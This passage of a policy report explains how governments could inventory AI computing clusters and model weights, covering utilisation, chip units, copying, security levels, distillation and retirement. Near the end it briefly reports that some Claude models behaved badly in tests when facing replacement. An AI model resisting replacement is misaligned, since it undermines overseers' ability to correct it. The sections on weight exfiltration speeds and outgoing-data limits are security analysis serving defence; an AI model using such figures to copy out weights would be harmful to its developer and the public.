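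The utilisation figure has to use the same number format as the peak. If a developer trains in an 8-bit format and reaches 35% of the 8-bit peak, it performs as many operations per second as it would at 70% of the 16-bit peak. An official who multiplied the 16-bit peak by 35% would count only half the operations.

The word "utilisation" can also mislead, because many operators use it for the share of time a chip has any work. That share can be close to 100% while the chip does a third of the arithmetic it could. In Ohio, the two tenants rent 85,000 of the 100,000 chips and the other 15,000 are idle. The rented chips reach about 41% of their peak. Since they are 85% of the total, the whole site reaches about 35%, the figure in the table. The developer's 60,000 chips alone did about 1.9 × 10^26 operations in the 90 days.

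Only 15% of the cluster is free for the Department of War to use, but a committee that saw only the 35% figure might conclude that two-thirds was. Most of the remaining gap is time that busy chips spend waiting for data or for one another, which another customer cannot use. Engineers can narrow the gap, but 41% of peak is normal for a large training run. Meta reported 38 to 43% when it trained Llama 3.1 on up to 16,000 H100s. To test the claim of redundancy behind AI Arsenal, members would need both the share of chips in use and the share of peak those chips reach.

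Electricity use is also not enough to establish how much computing a cluster did, because a chip waiting for data still draws a good deal of power. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers*, a public database of large sites, puts average power consumption at 60 to 80% of capacity, with idle time and maintenance accounting for the difference. Treating a 70% power figure as utilisation would overstate the Ohio cluster's work by a factor of two.

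### How the unit changes the ranking

Suppose another company, in Utah, has 50,000 B200s, from the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100. Each can do about 2,250 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, or 4,500 trillion at 8 bits.

| Unit | Ohio: 100,000 H100s | Utah: 50,000 B200s | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 50,000 | Ohio |
| Dense 16-bit operations per second | 9.9 × 10^19 | 1.1 × 10^20 | Utah |
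| Dense 8-bit operations per second | 2.0 × 10^20 | 2.3 × 10^20 | Utah |
| H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 114,000 | Utah |
| Power for computing equipment | 145 megawatts | 102 megawatts | Ohio |
| Estimated cost to build | $5.5 billion | $3.9 billion | Ohio |

The Utah cluster has half as many chips as the Ohio cluster, but only the Utah cluster crosses the 10^20 threshold at 16-bit precision. A legislature that ranked the two by chip count, power or cost would put the less capable cluster first.

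The same thing happens with real sites. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, is the largest AI data centre by power, with 1,037 megawatts and about 818,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has less power, at 946 megawatts, but the most computing capacity of any site, at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents. The power ranking is uncertain because the two sites differ by a factor of only 1.1, and Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The gap in computing capacity is larger, at a factor of about 1.4, but those figures depend partly on the power estimates and on guesses about which chips the sites contain.

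**Chip counts** are the worst figures for comparing fleets, though they are the easiest to check by inspecting a building. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* estimates that two data centres held 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips in January 2026. By Amazon's specifications, each chip has about two-thirds of an H100's 8-bit throughput, so together they equal roughly 850,000 H100s. The same number of TPUv7s would equal 3 million H100s.

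The word "chip" needs a definition. Nvidia's GB200 combines two B200 GPUs with an ordinary processor, and Nvidia also sells racks of 36 GB200s, which contain 72 GPUs. A reader could take "50,000 GB200s" to mean 50,000 GPUs or 100,000. Epoch AI's researchers find that the industry usually means 50,000. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investment firm's survey, also counts one rack as 72 GPUs. An official form should say "GPU packages", because each B200 package contains two pieces of silicon, and someone who counted those separately would report 144 per rack.

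**H100-equivalents** allow different chips to be added into one total, but they measure only arithmetic speed, so an H100 and an H200 each count as one. Epoch AI warns that an H100-equivalent from one chip may be more or less useful than one from another, depending on the job, and that the conversion is most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. The error can be large for running models. In a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Jason Li estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit throughput had grown 2.6-fold. A committee that followed only H100-equivalents would have missed a good part of the increase. The SCALE Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require officials to report processing power, the speed of connections between chips, and memory as separate metrics.

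**Megawatts** suit decisions about the electricity grid. The calculation starts from the chips:

*Power for computing equipment = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14*

The last factor is Epoch AI's allowance for other equipment, such as network switches. An H100's share of its server draws up to about 1.3 kilowatts, which gives 145 megawatts for the Ohio campus. Cooling and other losses add 20 to 40% at the site's peak, so the campus needs 174 to 203 megawatts in all. An entry in megawatts has to state which of these figures it uses.

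Power is a poor measure of growth in computing capacity, because newer chips do more computation per watt. OpenAI has disclosed that its computing fleet grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, a nine- or tenfold increase. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into H100-equivalents and finds an increase of about 17 times.

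Appropriators vote on **dollars**. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of computing equipment costs $38 billion to build, including $26 billion for servers and networks, with the rest going to land, buildings and utilities. It applies the same rate to every generation of chip, so the costs in the Ohio and Utah table are proportional to power. At that rate, the $29.5 billion request for AI Arsenal would buy about 780 megawatts. That would be enough for around 380,000 B200 GPUs, equivalent to some 860,000 H100s, or about three-quarters of the capacity of Colossus 2. Hardened buildings for classified work would cost more than commercial ones, which would reduce the capacity the request could buy, while chips newer than the B200 would increase it. This estimate is rough, and the Department could have included a better one in its budget request.

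Purchase prices are harder to compare across companies. Nvidia's customers pay a price that includes Nvidia's profit margin, while Epoch AI records TPUs at the lower price Google pays Broadcom and its other suppliers to make them. The same recorded spending therefore buys different amounts of computing depending on whether the chips are TPUs or Nvidia's.

### Counting each chip once

If every party to the Ohio cluster files a declaration, the leasing company will list 100,000 chips, the cloud company 100,000, the AI developer 60,000 and the Department of War 25,000. An official who adds these up will report 285,000 chips to Congress.

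Epoch AI avoids counting rented chips twice by keeping two separate datasets. *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips towards the cloud company, while *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts them towards the laboratory that rents them. For the second dataset, Epoch AI also subtracts whatever a laboratory's parent company rents to others. According to the *AI Chip Users Documentation*, capacity that Anthropic rents from Google does not count towards Google DeepMind. Each dataset gives a sensible total, but adding the two totals together gives a meaningless figure.

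Government officials can do better than this because they can ask all the parties. The operator would file the full entry and give the cluster an identifier. The owner and the tenants would file only that identifier and their shares. The agency would take its total from the operators' entries and use the other filings to check them. If the cloud company records 60,000 chips for the developer and the developer claims 70,000, an official can find out which figure is wrong.

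Several arrangements complicate the rule.

Tenants can rent their capacity out again. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes how Microsoft rents capacity from "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, and then rents it out to its own customers. The neocloud knows only that Microsoft is its tenant. Microsoft would have to report its own customers, or the inventory would show a cloud company as the user of chips that an AI developer is using. Ownership can be just as complicated, since joint ventures own some AI data centres and lenders hold others as collateral. Tenants also change during the year. Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI owns. A snapshot on the reporting date is enough for the total, but the operator should report each tenant's chip-hours over the whole period. A customer that rents 60,000 chips for half a quarter gets the same number of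 chip-hours as one that rents 30,000 for the full quarter.

Reports on computing capacity abroad have to record ownership, location and use separately. Many clusters are available over the internet, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a cluster's location does not necessarily determine who uses it. The SCALE Act calls for three figures on rival countries: hardware inside the country, hardware elsewhere that the country's organisations own or control, and hardware elsewhere that they only rent. No chip can fall into more than one category, so officials can add the figures together. An American inventory could apply the same categories to the United States, which would show, for example, how much of a company's capacity is outside the reach of American emergency powers.

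The May 2025 agreement with the United Arab Emirates shows why capacity reports need separate lines for cooling, ownership and use. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) describes plans for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and for imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. If the five gigawatts are all for computing equipment, the campus could run about 2.5 million B200s, or five years of imports. If they include cooling, it could run about two million. These figures don't show who would own or use the chips.

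When capacity is split, it can be unclear where one cluster ends. In its database, Epoch AI treats buildings as one data centre if they are near each other, usually within 10 kilometres, and share an operator or hardware owner, whether or not a network connects them. That definition suits a map, but a legislature that cares about training would want the operator to list each building's chips once and then state the largest number that can work on one job, including chips at other campuses if a fast enough link exists. The operator should also disclose connections to neighbouring clusters under other names. Otherwise, two affiliated companies with 50,500 H100s each could share a site and a network while each stayed under a threshold of 10^20.

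Idle chips belong in the total, because their owner could put them to work tomorrow. The 15,000 unrented chips in Ohio therefore stay in the cluster's peak capacity. Chips in a warehouse are different, since they need servers, power and a building before they can do anything, and installation can take weeks or months. The status field keeps these apart, as long as each chip has exactly one status on the reporting date:

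| Status | Meaning | In the total for running capacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | The buyer has a contract but no chips | No |
| Stored | The custodian has the chips but has not installed them | No; report separately |
| Installed | In servers, but without power or still under test | No; report separately |
| Running | Available for work, whether busy or idle | Yes |
| Retired | Permanently out of service | No; record where the chips went |

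Chips on their way to a customer can go undeclared. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler rather than the company that will use the chips. The simplest rule is that whoever physically holds the chips on the reporting date, including a manufacturer or assembler, lists them.

### How much exists, and who has it

Nobody has counted the world's AI chips. The best public estimates come from Epoch AI, whose researchers work from company accounts, analysts' reports and disclosures by the chipmakers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the global total in May 2026 at around 20 million H100-equivalents, two hundred times the Ohio cluster.

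Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Google alone owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Google's TPUs account for almost 4 million of those, with a confidence interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. An agency could therefore cover most of the world's capacity with declarations from five companies, although many of the remaining owners are small and hard to find.

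Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and any capacity they rent abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that smugglers shipped more than 100,000 A100s and H100s to China in 2024. Those chips would add noticeably to a stock of about a million H100-equivalents but would not bring China's total near that of the American companies.

The ceiling in the draft SCALE Act is also 5%, but it is a share of the hardware in the United States, while Epoch AI's figure is a share of the world's hardware. If China has just over 5% of the world's total, the United States can have at most 95%, so China's stock must already exceed 5% of the American stock. On these figures, rivals would be over the ceiling on the day the bill became law. The official figure might be lower, because the draft counts only hardware in certain export-control categories.

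All these estimates have wide margins. For most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for chip sales, the top is about twice the bottom. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia, which has disclosed total shipments for recent generations, and least confident about Amazon's Trainium. Its totals are too low because they leave out smaller chip designers and unsold stock. They also overstate running capacity, since they count retired chips and delivered chips that haven't been switched on. Epoch AI thinks retirements matter little so far because recent shipments are so much larger than old ones.

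The estimates of who uses the chips are less certain than those of who owns them. For December 2025, Epoch AI gives the following figures for five American developers, in H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
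| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, less than a third of the world's total. Cloud customers, advertising systems and other companies use most of the rest. An inventory limited to the leading AI developers would miss all of this capacity, including chips that a cloud company could rent to a new developer next month.

The interval for Google DeepMind is so wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among its own laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers. Google has this information, so a legal duty to report it would narrow the interval more than any amount of further outside research.

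Overlapping intervals can also mislead. Part of the uncertainty about each company's Nvidia chips comes from not knowing how many Nvidia sold in total. If the estimate of that total is too high, the estimates for all of Nvidia's customers are probably too high, but their order may still be right. For the same reason, the ratio between two countries' totals can be more reliable than either total. The American and Chinese totals share fewer of these errors than they used to, because Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of computing power in China.

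Epoch AI's database of individual sites shows where chips are, which the ownership estimates do not. Epoch builds it largely from satellite images and building permits. The database covers 96 data centres with 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment, most of them in the United States. The researchers estimate that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30 to 79%. The missing sites include many below 100 megawatts, and a cluster on a military base would probably be that small.

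Neither dataset can supply the baseline for AI Arsenal. The ownership figures put the US national laboratories under "Other" and have no line for the Department of War. An outside researcher could perhaps find a few of the Department's largest clusters, but only the offices that run the clusters know how many chips they have.

Any total an agency reports needs a date because computing capacity is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, the capacity that chipmakers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs with the combined capacity of 2 million H100s, a tenth of the world total as of that May.

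## Recording model weights that can be copied

Suppose the AI developer that rents 60,000 chips in Ohio has used them to train a language model called Heron, which has 1.05 trillion weights. Like the Ohio cluster, Heron is imaginary but realistic. An inspector could walk past the chips and count them, but Heron is a set of files, and by the time anyone asks for a declaration it exists in several versions and thousands of copies. An official therefore has to decide what counts as one model before counting anything.

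### What one entry should describe

The developer began with a base model, which can continue text but makes a poor assistant, and trained three more versions from it. Heron Assistant serves the public. Heron Plain has similar abilities but no training to refuse dangerous requests, and the developer's researchers use it for safety tests. Heron Cyber has extra training in computer security and is available only to vetted customers. The developer keeps all four versions in three number formats at each of five sites. At one site it also keeps 200 checkpoints from the original training run and 500 small add-on files that adapt Heron Assistant to individual customers.

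| Unit | Count for Heron |
|---|---|
| Model families | 1 |
| Finished versions | 4 |
| Sets of weights, counting each number format | 12 |
| Sets of weights, checkpoints and add-on files | 712 |
| Stored copies of all these | 760 |

The developer could truthfully declare any of these figures, so a company that declares 760 models may hold less than one that declares two.

Routine engineering produces most of the files. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. It changes the weights slightly and produces a complete new set as large as the original. Quantisation compresses a model by rounding each weight to a coarser value that takes up fewer bits. Heron takes up 2.1 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, 1.05 terabytes at 8 bits and just over half a terabyte at 4 bits. The compressed model usually performs slightly worse but has the same abilities.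 Engineers can also merge two fine-tuned versions by averaging their weights, without further training.

The 500 add-on files are adapters. A large model consists mostly of big tables of weights, and one table of 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns contains 268 million of them. A common kind of adapter leaves that table unchanged and stores two smaller ones, each 16,384 by 16, which together contain about 524,000 weights. The computer multiplies the two smaller tables together and adds the result to the original. An adapter for all of Heron would take up about 4 gigabytes, a five-hundredth of the model's size, and would be useless without the model.

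None of this usually gives the developer a new capability, but there are exceptions. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on internal models, describes OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Cyber as a version of GPT-5.4 with additional training for cyber capabilities and fewer restrictions. The essay contrasts it with GPT-5.5 Cyber, which OpenAI trained mainly to refuse less often. A legislator would want to see both, since either could help an attacker more than the standard version does.

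Product names are a poor unit for counting model weights. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 has broader filters, and Mythos 5 is available by invitation only. An official who listed them by product would count two models and might conclude that only the few sites serving Mythos 5 needed strict protection, even though a thief could get the same weights from any server that runs Fable 5.

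Legal definitions can also split one model into many. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by U.S. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, defines an AI model as "the set of parameter values or weights" that define a particular mathematical function. Under a literal reading, the 4-bit copy of Heron is a different model from the 16-bit copy because rounding has changed the values.

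A family tree of versions avoids both problems. The inventory has one entry for each version that differs in what it can do or will agree to do, and each entry names its parent. Everything else goes inside an existing entry:

| What the custodian has | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Another copy, or the same weights in a new file layout | Add the site or file code to the existing entry |
| A version compressed to fewer bits | Add the format to the existing entry |
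| Adapters | Give their number under the parent; make a new entry if one changes the result of a hazard test |
| A fine-tuned version | New entry with one parent |
| A merged version | New entry naming every parent |
| Checkpoints | One line for the training run; a new entry for any checkpoint that staff use or move elsewhere |

Heron then has four entries in one family, one for each version. An official can report those totals to a committee, and anyone who needs the detail can find the 712 files listed under the entries.

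The weakness of this rule is that the developer decides which changes matter. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report includes an appendix on its AI models, which *Closing the AI Security Gap* praises as a public example of an internal inventory. But the appendix appears to group models by name, so any internal derivative of Claude Opus 4.6 would come under that name even if it behaved quite differently. The essay also warns that a developer may never test some internal derivatives. It recommends an automatic check of every internal model to decide which need full evaluation. An inventory law could require developers to run that check and report how many models have not yet gone through it.

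### The fields of the record

The entry for Heron Assistant might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | HERON-02 |
| File codes | One cryptographic hash for each format |
| Parent | HERON-01, the base model |
| Parameters and formats | 1.05 trillion; 16, 8 and 4 bits |
| Training compute | 2.1 × 10^26 operations, including 1.9 × 10^26 for the parent |
| Developer | The company that trained it |
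| Custodians | The developer; two cloud companies |
| Sites | Five; addresses in the classified annex |
| Access to the files | 24 people and six software services |
| Access to run it without filters | 900 staff and contractors |
| Security | Level 3 at four sites, level 2 at one; outside assessment in June 2026 |
| Status | Deployed to the public since March 2026 |
| Evaluated hazards | Cyber: above the developer's threshold; biology: below it; both tested in February 2026 |

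A cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. If two sites report the same hash, they almost certainly hold the same file, and an official can establish this without seeing the weights. Different hashes don't prove that the weights differ, because encrypting identical weights or saving them in a different file layout also changes the hash. An inventory should therefore list hashes under the identifier, not in place of it. A hash also stops matching a model if the model's weights change after it is finished. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) makes this point in discussing brain-inspired chips that adjust their weights as they run. For such a chip, a hash would be out of date almost immediately. Today's large language models run with fixed weights, so this is a minor problem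 for now.

Officials also need parent entries to add up training compute. If the developer merged Heron Assistant (2.1 × 10^26 operations) with Heron Cyber (2.0 × 10^26), both figures would include the same 1.9 × 10^26 operations for the base model. Counting those once gives a total of 2.2 × 10^26, while adding the two figures would give 4.1 × 10^26. The draft Great American AI Act sets a threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning by the model's developer. It is less clear how much of the total counts when a different company does the fine-tuning. If the parent is on record, officials can calculate the figure whichever way a court reads the law.

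Parameter count and training compute are useful for finding models that deserve a closer look, but they are poor measures of danger. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, noted in its 2024 report on open-weight models that Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperformed the older Llama 2 with 70 billion on several benchmarks. NTIA's *Recommendations* add that some biological design tools have only a few hundred million parameters. The hazard field therefore has to contain test results, along with who ran the test, when, and whether the model still had its filters. Custodians should be allowed to answer "not tested", or they will be tempted to write "none found" for untested models.

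The custodian field matters most when a model's weights leave its developer. If the developer installs Heron on a classified network that the Department of War runs, the Department becomes a custodian, and the developer may have no way to tell what happens to the files. If the Department only sends questions to Heron over a secure connection, it is a customer and holds no weights. A list of contracts would show the same supplier in both cases.

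Access needs two lines, one for using a model and one for copying its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people used Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. That was a serious exposure to misuse, but chatting with a model does not let anyone download its weights, so adding those 50,000 people to the 24 who can read Heron's files would produce a meaningless total. The count of who can read the weights should also include software services, because a hacker who takes over a backup program with that permission doesn't need an employee's password.

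Finally, the inventory should record the status of models the public has never heard of. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and tests "many different exploratory versions" that it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Six statuses would cover most cases: in training, in internal use, deployed, retired, openly released and deleted. A quarterly form would miss a powerful model that a company began using internally the day after filing. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, proposes a risk report whenever a developer deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and the same event could trigger an inventory update.

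### What copying does to the numbers

In the 16-bit format, Heron's weights take up 2.1 terabytes, or 16.8 trillion bits. A link that carries 10 gigabits a second can copy them in 1,680 seconds (28 minutes), though delays and other traffic would make a real transfer somewhat slower. The original stays where it was, so there are then two identical models.

| Speed of the link | 16-bit Heron | 4-bit Heron |
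|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit a second | 194 days | 49 days |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 10 gigabits a second | 28 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 400 gigabits a second | 42 seconds | 11 seconds |

The last row is the speed of the network connection to a single chip in Ohio. Copying is routine inside a data centre, because servers have to load the weights before they can answer users. Suppose the developer uses 40,000 of its chips to serve Heron Assistant in the 8-bit format, with 16 chips for each running copy. There are then 2,500 copies in the chips' memory, in addition to those on disk. If the developer switches half of these chips to another job overnight, the number in memory falls to 1,250, then returns to 2,500 in the morning.

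A copy count therefore doesn't measure capability in the way that a missile count measures firepower. A developer with twenty copies of Heron but only enough chips to run one can do no more than a developer with a single copy. Getting the first copy matters most. After that, the amount of work a custodian can get from the model depends on its chips, so a model's entry should list the identifiers of the clusters that run it.

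A stocktake would not reveal a theft either, because all 760 stored copies would still be in place. The custodian has to notice the copying as it happens or find traces of it in the logs.

The table also shows why security specialists disagree about limits on outgoing data. If the hardware around the weights could send out only 1 megabit a second, a thief would need more than six months to extract the 16-bit files over the network. The same limit would allow about 30,000 tokens (text fragments of about four bytes each) a second, enough for some 600 simultaneous conversations at 50 tokens a second. That would be enough for a research group but not for a public service. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) reports heated debate among the experts interviewed, some of whom thought such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very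 harmful to it. Both views are plausible if the experts had different kinds of service in mind. A limit that looks safe for the 16-bit files would protect the 4-bit files for only a quarter as long.

### Custodians or copies

One could conclude that a legislature should ignore copies and ask only about authorised custodians, access and security. Governments have long tracked secret cryptographic keys, which are also easy to copy, largely through named custodians. For model weights, too, custodians, access and security arrangements change slowly enough to report, and members can act on what they learn. For example, a committee could ask why 400 people can read the weights of a dangerous model, but it would have no obvious question to ask after learning that there are 2,500 copies in memory.

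However, experts disagree about how well the number of people with access measures security. Some of RAND's experts insisted that nobody can secure weights unless that number is very small, perhaps in the low tens, while others considered such a reduction unnecessary or impractical. RAND suggests giving most staff a restricted software interface that lets them work with the weights but not copy them. With a good interface, a developer with 200 authorised users could be safer than one with 30 who can all download the files. Developers should therefore report on the form how many people can obtain the complete files, including technicians at cloud companies who administer the machines.

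Copies are worth counting because each one is another place to steal the weights from. RAND warns that excellent security is of no use if less secure copies exist elsewhere, and considers it critical to centralise all copies on a limited number of monitored systems. Suppose each site has a 2% chance of having the weights stolen in a year, independently of the others. With five sites, the chance of at least one theft is 9.6% (1 − 0.98^5), and with twenty it is 33%. But the security of the sites can matter more than their number. Four sites at 1% and one at 20% give a combined chance of 23%, nearly all of it from the weak site, which a committee could not detect from the number of copies alone.

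A list of authorised custodians also omits unauthorised copies. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a May 2025 talk, that researchers at AI laboratories sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, though she expected the practice to decline. A custodian could describe its five official sites accurately without knowing that an engineer took a copy home two years ago.

On balance, the public or classified report should list custodians, sites, access and security, while each custodian keeps a register of stored copies and lets inspectors see it. The number of copies each custodian found outside approved sites since the last report is still worth sending to the legislature, along with the number of machines the custodian searched. Without the number of machines, legislators couldn't tell whether a count of zero meant that a search found nothing or that nobody searched.

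### Security levels

The security field needs a scale that different companies can use. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and staff at AI companies, and set out five levels according to the attackers that a system can probably stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs |
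| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers; monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled insiders | Central storage; interfaces that make copying harder |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone |

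RAND also suggests increasing the number of independent layers of defence, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It presents all this as guidance, not as a certification standard. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed greatly about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. An entry of "SL2" is therefore reasonably meaningful, but the meaning of "SL4" depends a good deal on who did the assessment.

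Leading developers seem to be at about SL3. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few starting on SL4 measures and some much further behind. In 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3. The difference may reflect a year of progress, but both estimates are individual judgements, not measurements. The essay mentions some Anthropic controls that go beyond SL3, including limits on outgoing data, but the company enforces them in its network, while SL4 requires enforcement in hardware. It also lists lapses at Anthropic, such as a reported breach in April 2026 in which unauthorised users reached the Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Reaching a model is different from taking its weights, but the breach does little to support a higher rating.

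Companies' descriptions of their security are hard to place on RAND's scale. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated on 19 October 2026, names no RAND level. It states a goal of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", which could describe SL3 or something a little better. In May the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October its engineers had built a prototype of a highly secure working environment, though without matching physical security, and the company planned to run models in isolated environments soon. Google DeepMind's framework has recommended RAND levels from SL2 to SL4 for different capabilities, according to *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, an older and sharply critical commentary. A recommended level is a target, so an inventory would need to record separately the level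 a site has reached.

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable. A task force of laboratory, government and data-centre specialists now wants companies to be able to achieve it by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes attackers with budgets of up to $1 billion and the equivalent of 1,000 expert staff. All systems that read the weights directly would sit in "weight enclaves", each inside a single facility and with a physical limit on outgoing data. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives.

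These enclaves would make the inventory much easier to keep, because every large movement of weights would require someone to carry an object through a door. They would also be hard to work in. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training one model across distant sites might become infeasible, and that today's commercial accelerators lack some of the protections they call for. If a legislature required SL5 now, companies could not yet buy the equipment they would need to comply.

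The form should record the security level of each site and the name of the assessor. An average across sites would be misleading, because Heron Assistant's four sites at SL3 do nothing to protect the copy at SL2.

### Distillation

Someone can also acquire much of Heron's ability without access to its files by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. The new model has its own weights and may have a different size and design. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller versions, but others distill models without permission.

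Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* says that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, ran a distillation campaign of over 13 million exchanges with Claude, targeting agentic coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The attribution is Anthropic's own and rests on technical records that outsiders cannot examine. Still, Anthropic caught the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, which gave it an unusual opportunity to compare the traffic with the eventual product. Distillation has continued, and Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) lists it among the seven kinds of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

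During such a campaign, every field in Claude's entry would stay accurate, and evidence of the copying would be in the customer logs. Even with those logs, it can be hard to tell when ordinary use becomes a successful attack. According to the commentary on Anthropic's August report, the company's test requires both roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and a real improvement in the imitating model on high-risk tasks such as coding, cyber-attacks or biology. The MiniMax campaign had 1,300 times that volume, but it would meet the test only if the imitating model also improved on such tasks.

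An inventory can partly cover distillation with a "teacher" field, separate from "parent", that lists the models whose answers a developer used in training. This would work for a company distilling its own models. But a foreign company that secretly distilled Heron would not file an American declaration, and an American company that did the same would have a strong reason to leave the field blank.

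An inventory of weights also misses technical knowledge. In a later study, RAND notes that a company can centralise and secure its weights, but that the insights behind them are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. An engineer who changes jobs may remember enough to help a rival train a comparable model without copying any file that an inventory could record.

### Open release

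If the developer publishes Heron's weights for anyone to download, the list of custodians becomes pointless within hours. RAND says there is no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is publicly available. An unintended release has the same effect. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

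The entry should stay in the inventory, but it should now give the release date, the hashes of the published files, the results of hazard tests, and whether the release was deliberate. Officials can stop recording sites and access for that version. They can still use the hashes to identify exact copies and the family tree to record models that other companies build from it. The rest of the family still needs protection. If the developer published only the base model, Heron Cyber would still be secret and might still be worth stealing.

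Releasing a model's weights is the one change of status that nobody can reverse. NTIA observed that once a capability appears in an open-weight model, it may be impossible to remove it from circulation entirely, so restrictions work best before release. It suggested tracking the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in an open one. Officials could calculate this runway from an inventory with dated hazard tests for both kinds of model. If closed models first passed a cyber test in January and an open model first passed it in September, legislators had eight months to prepare. The Great American AI Act draft treats releasing weights as a possible "substantial modification" of a frontier model. A law could require an updated inventory entry at the same point, before the weights are released.

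### Retired and deleted models

Companies withdraw old models from service because keeping them available is expensive, but they may keep the files. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It wants to be able to bring models back for users and researchers. It also mentions that some Claude models behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement and, more speculatively, that models may have interests of their own.

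Preserving retired models takes little storage. Fifty models the size of Heron would take up 105 terabytes, which fits on a handful of large disks. Protecting them is harder. An old model may get little attention from its owner's security staff while remaining useful to a thief, and its hazard tests may have been run before anyone knew which hazards to look for. A retired model's entry should therefore keep every field and include the date of its most recent tests.

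A model listed as "retired" may also still be in use. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives 5 January 2026 as the date the company retired the model, the first to go through its full retirement process. But according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*, the company made an exception because of Opus 3's popularity and did not shut it down completely. The status field should record who, if anyone, can still use a retired model.

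The promise also lasts only as long as the company does. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights if the company ceases to exist. This would matter for security as well as preservation, because a bankrupt developer's files could pass to creditors with no experience of guarding them. An inventory could include a successor custodian that each developer names in advance.

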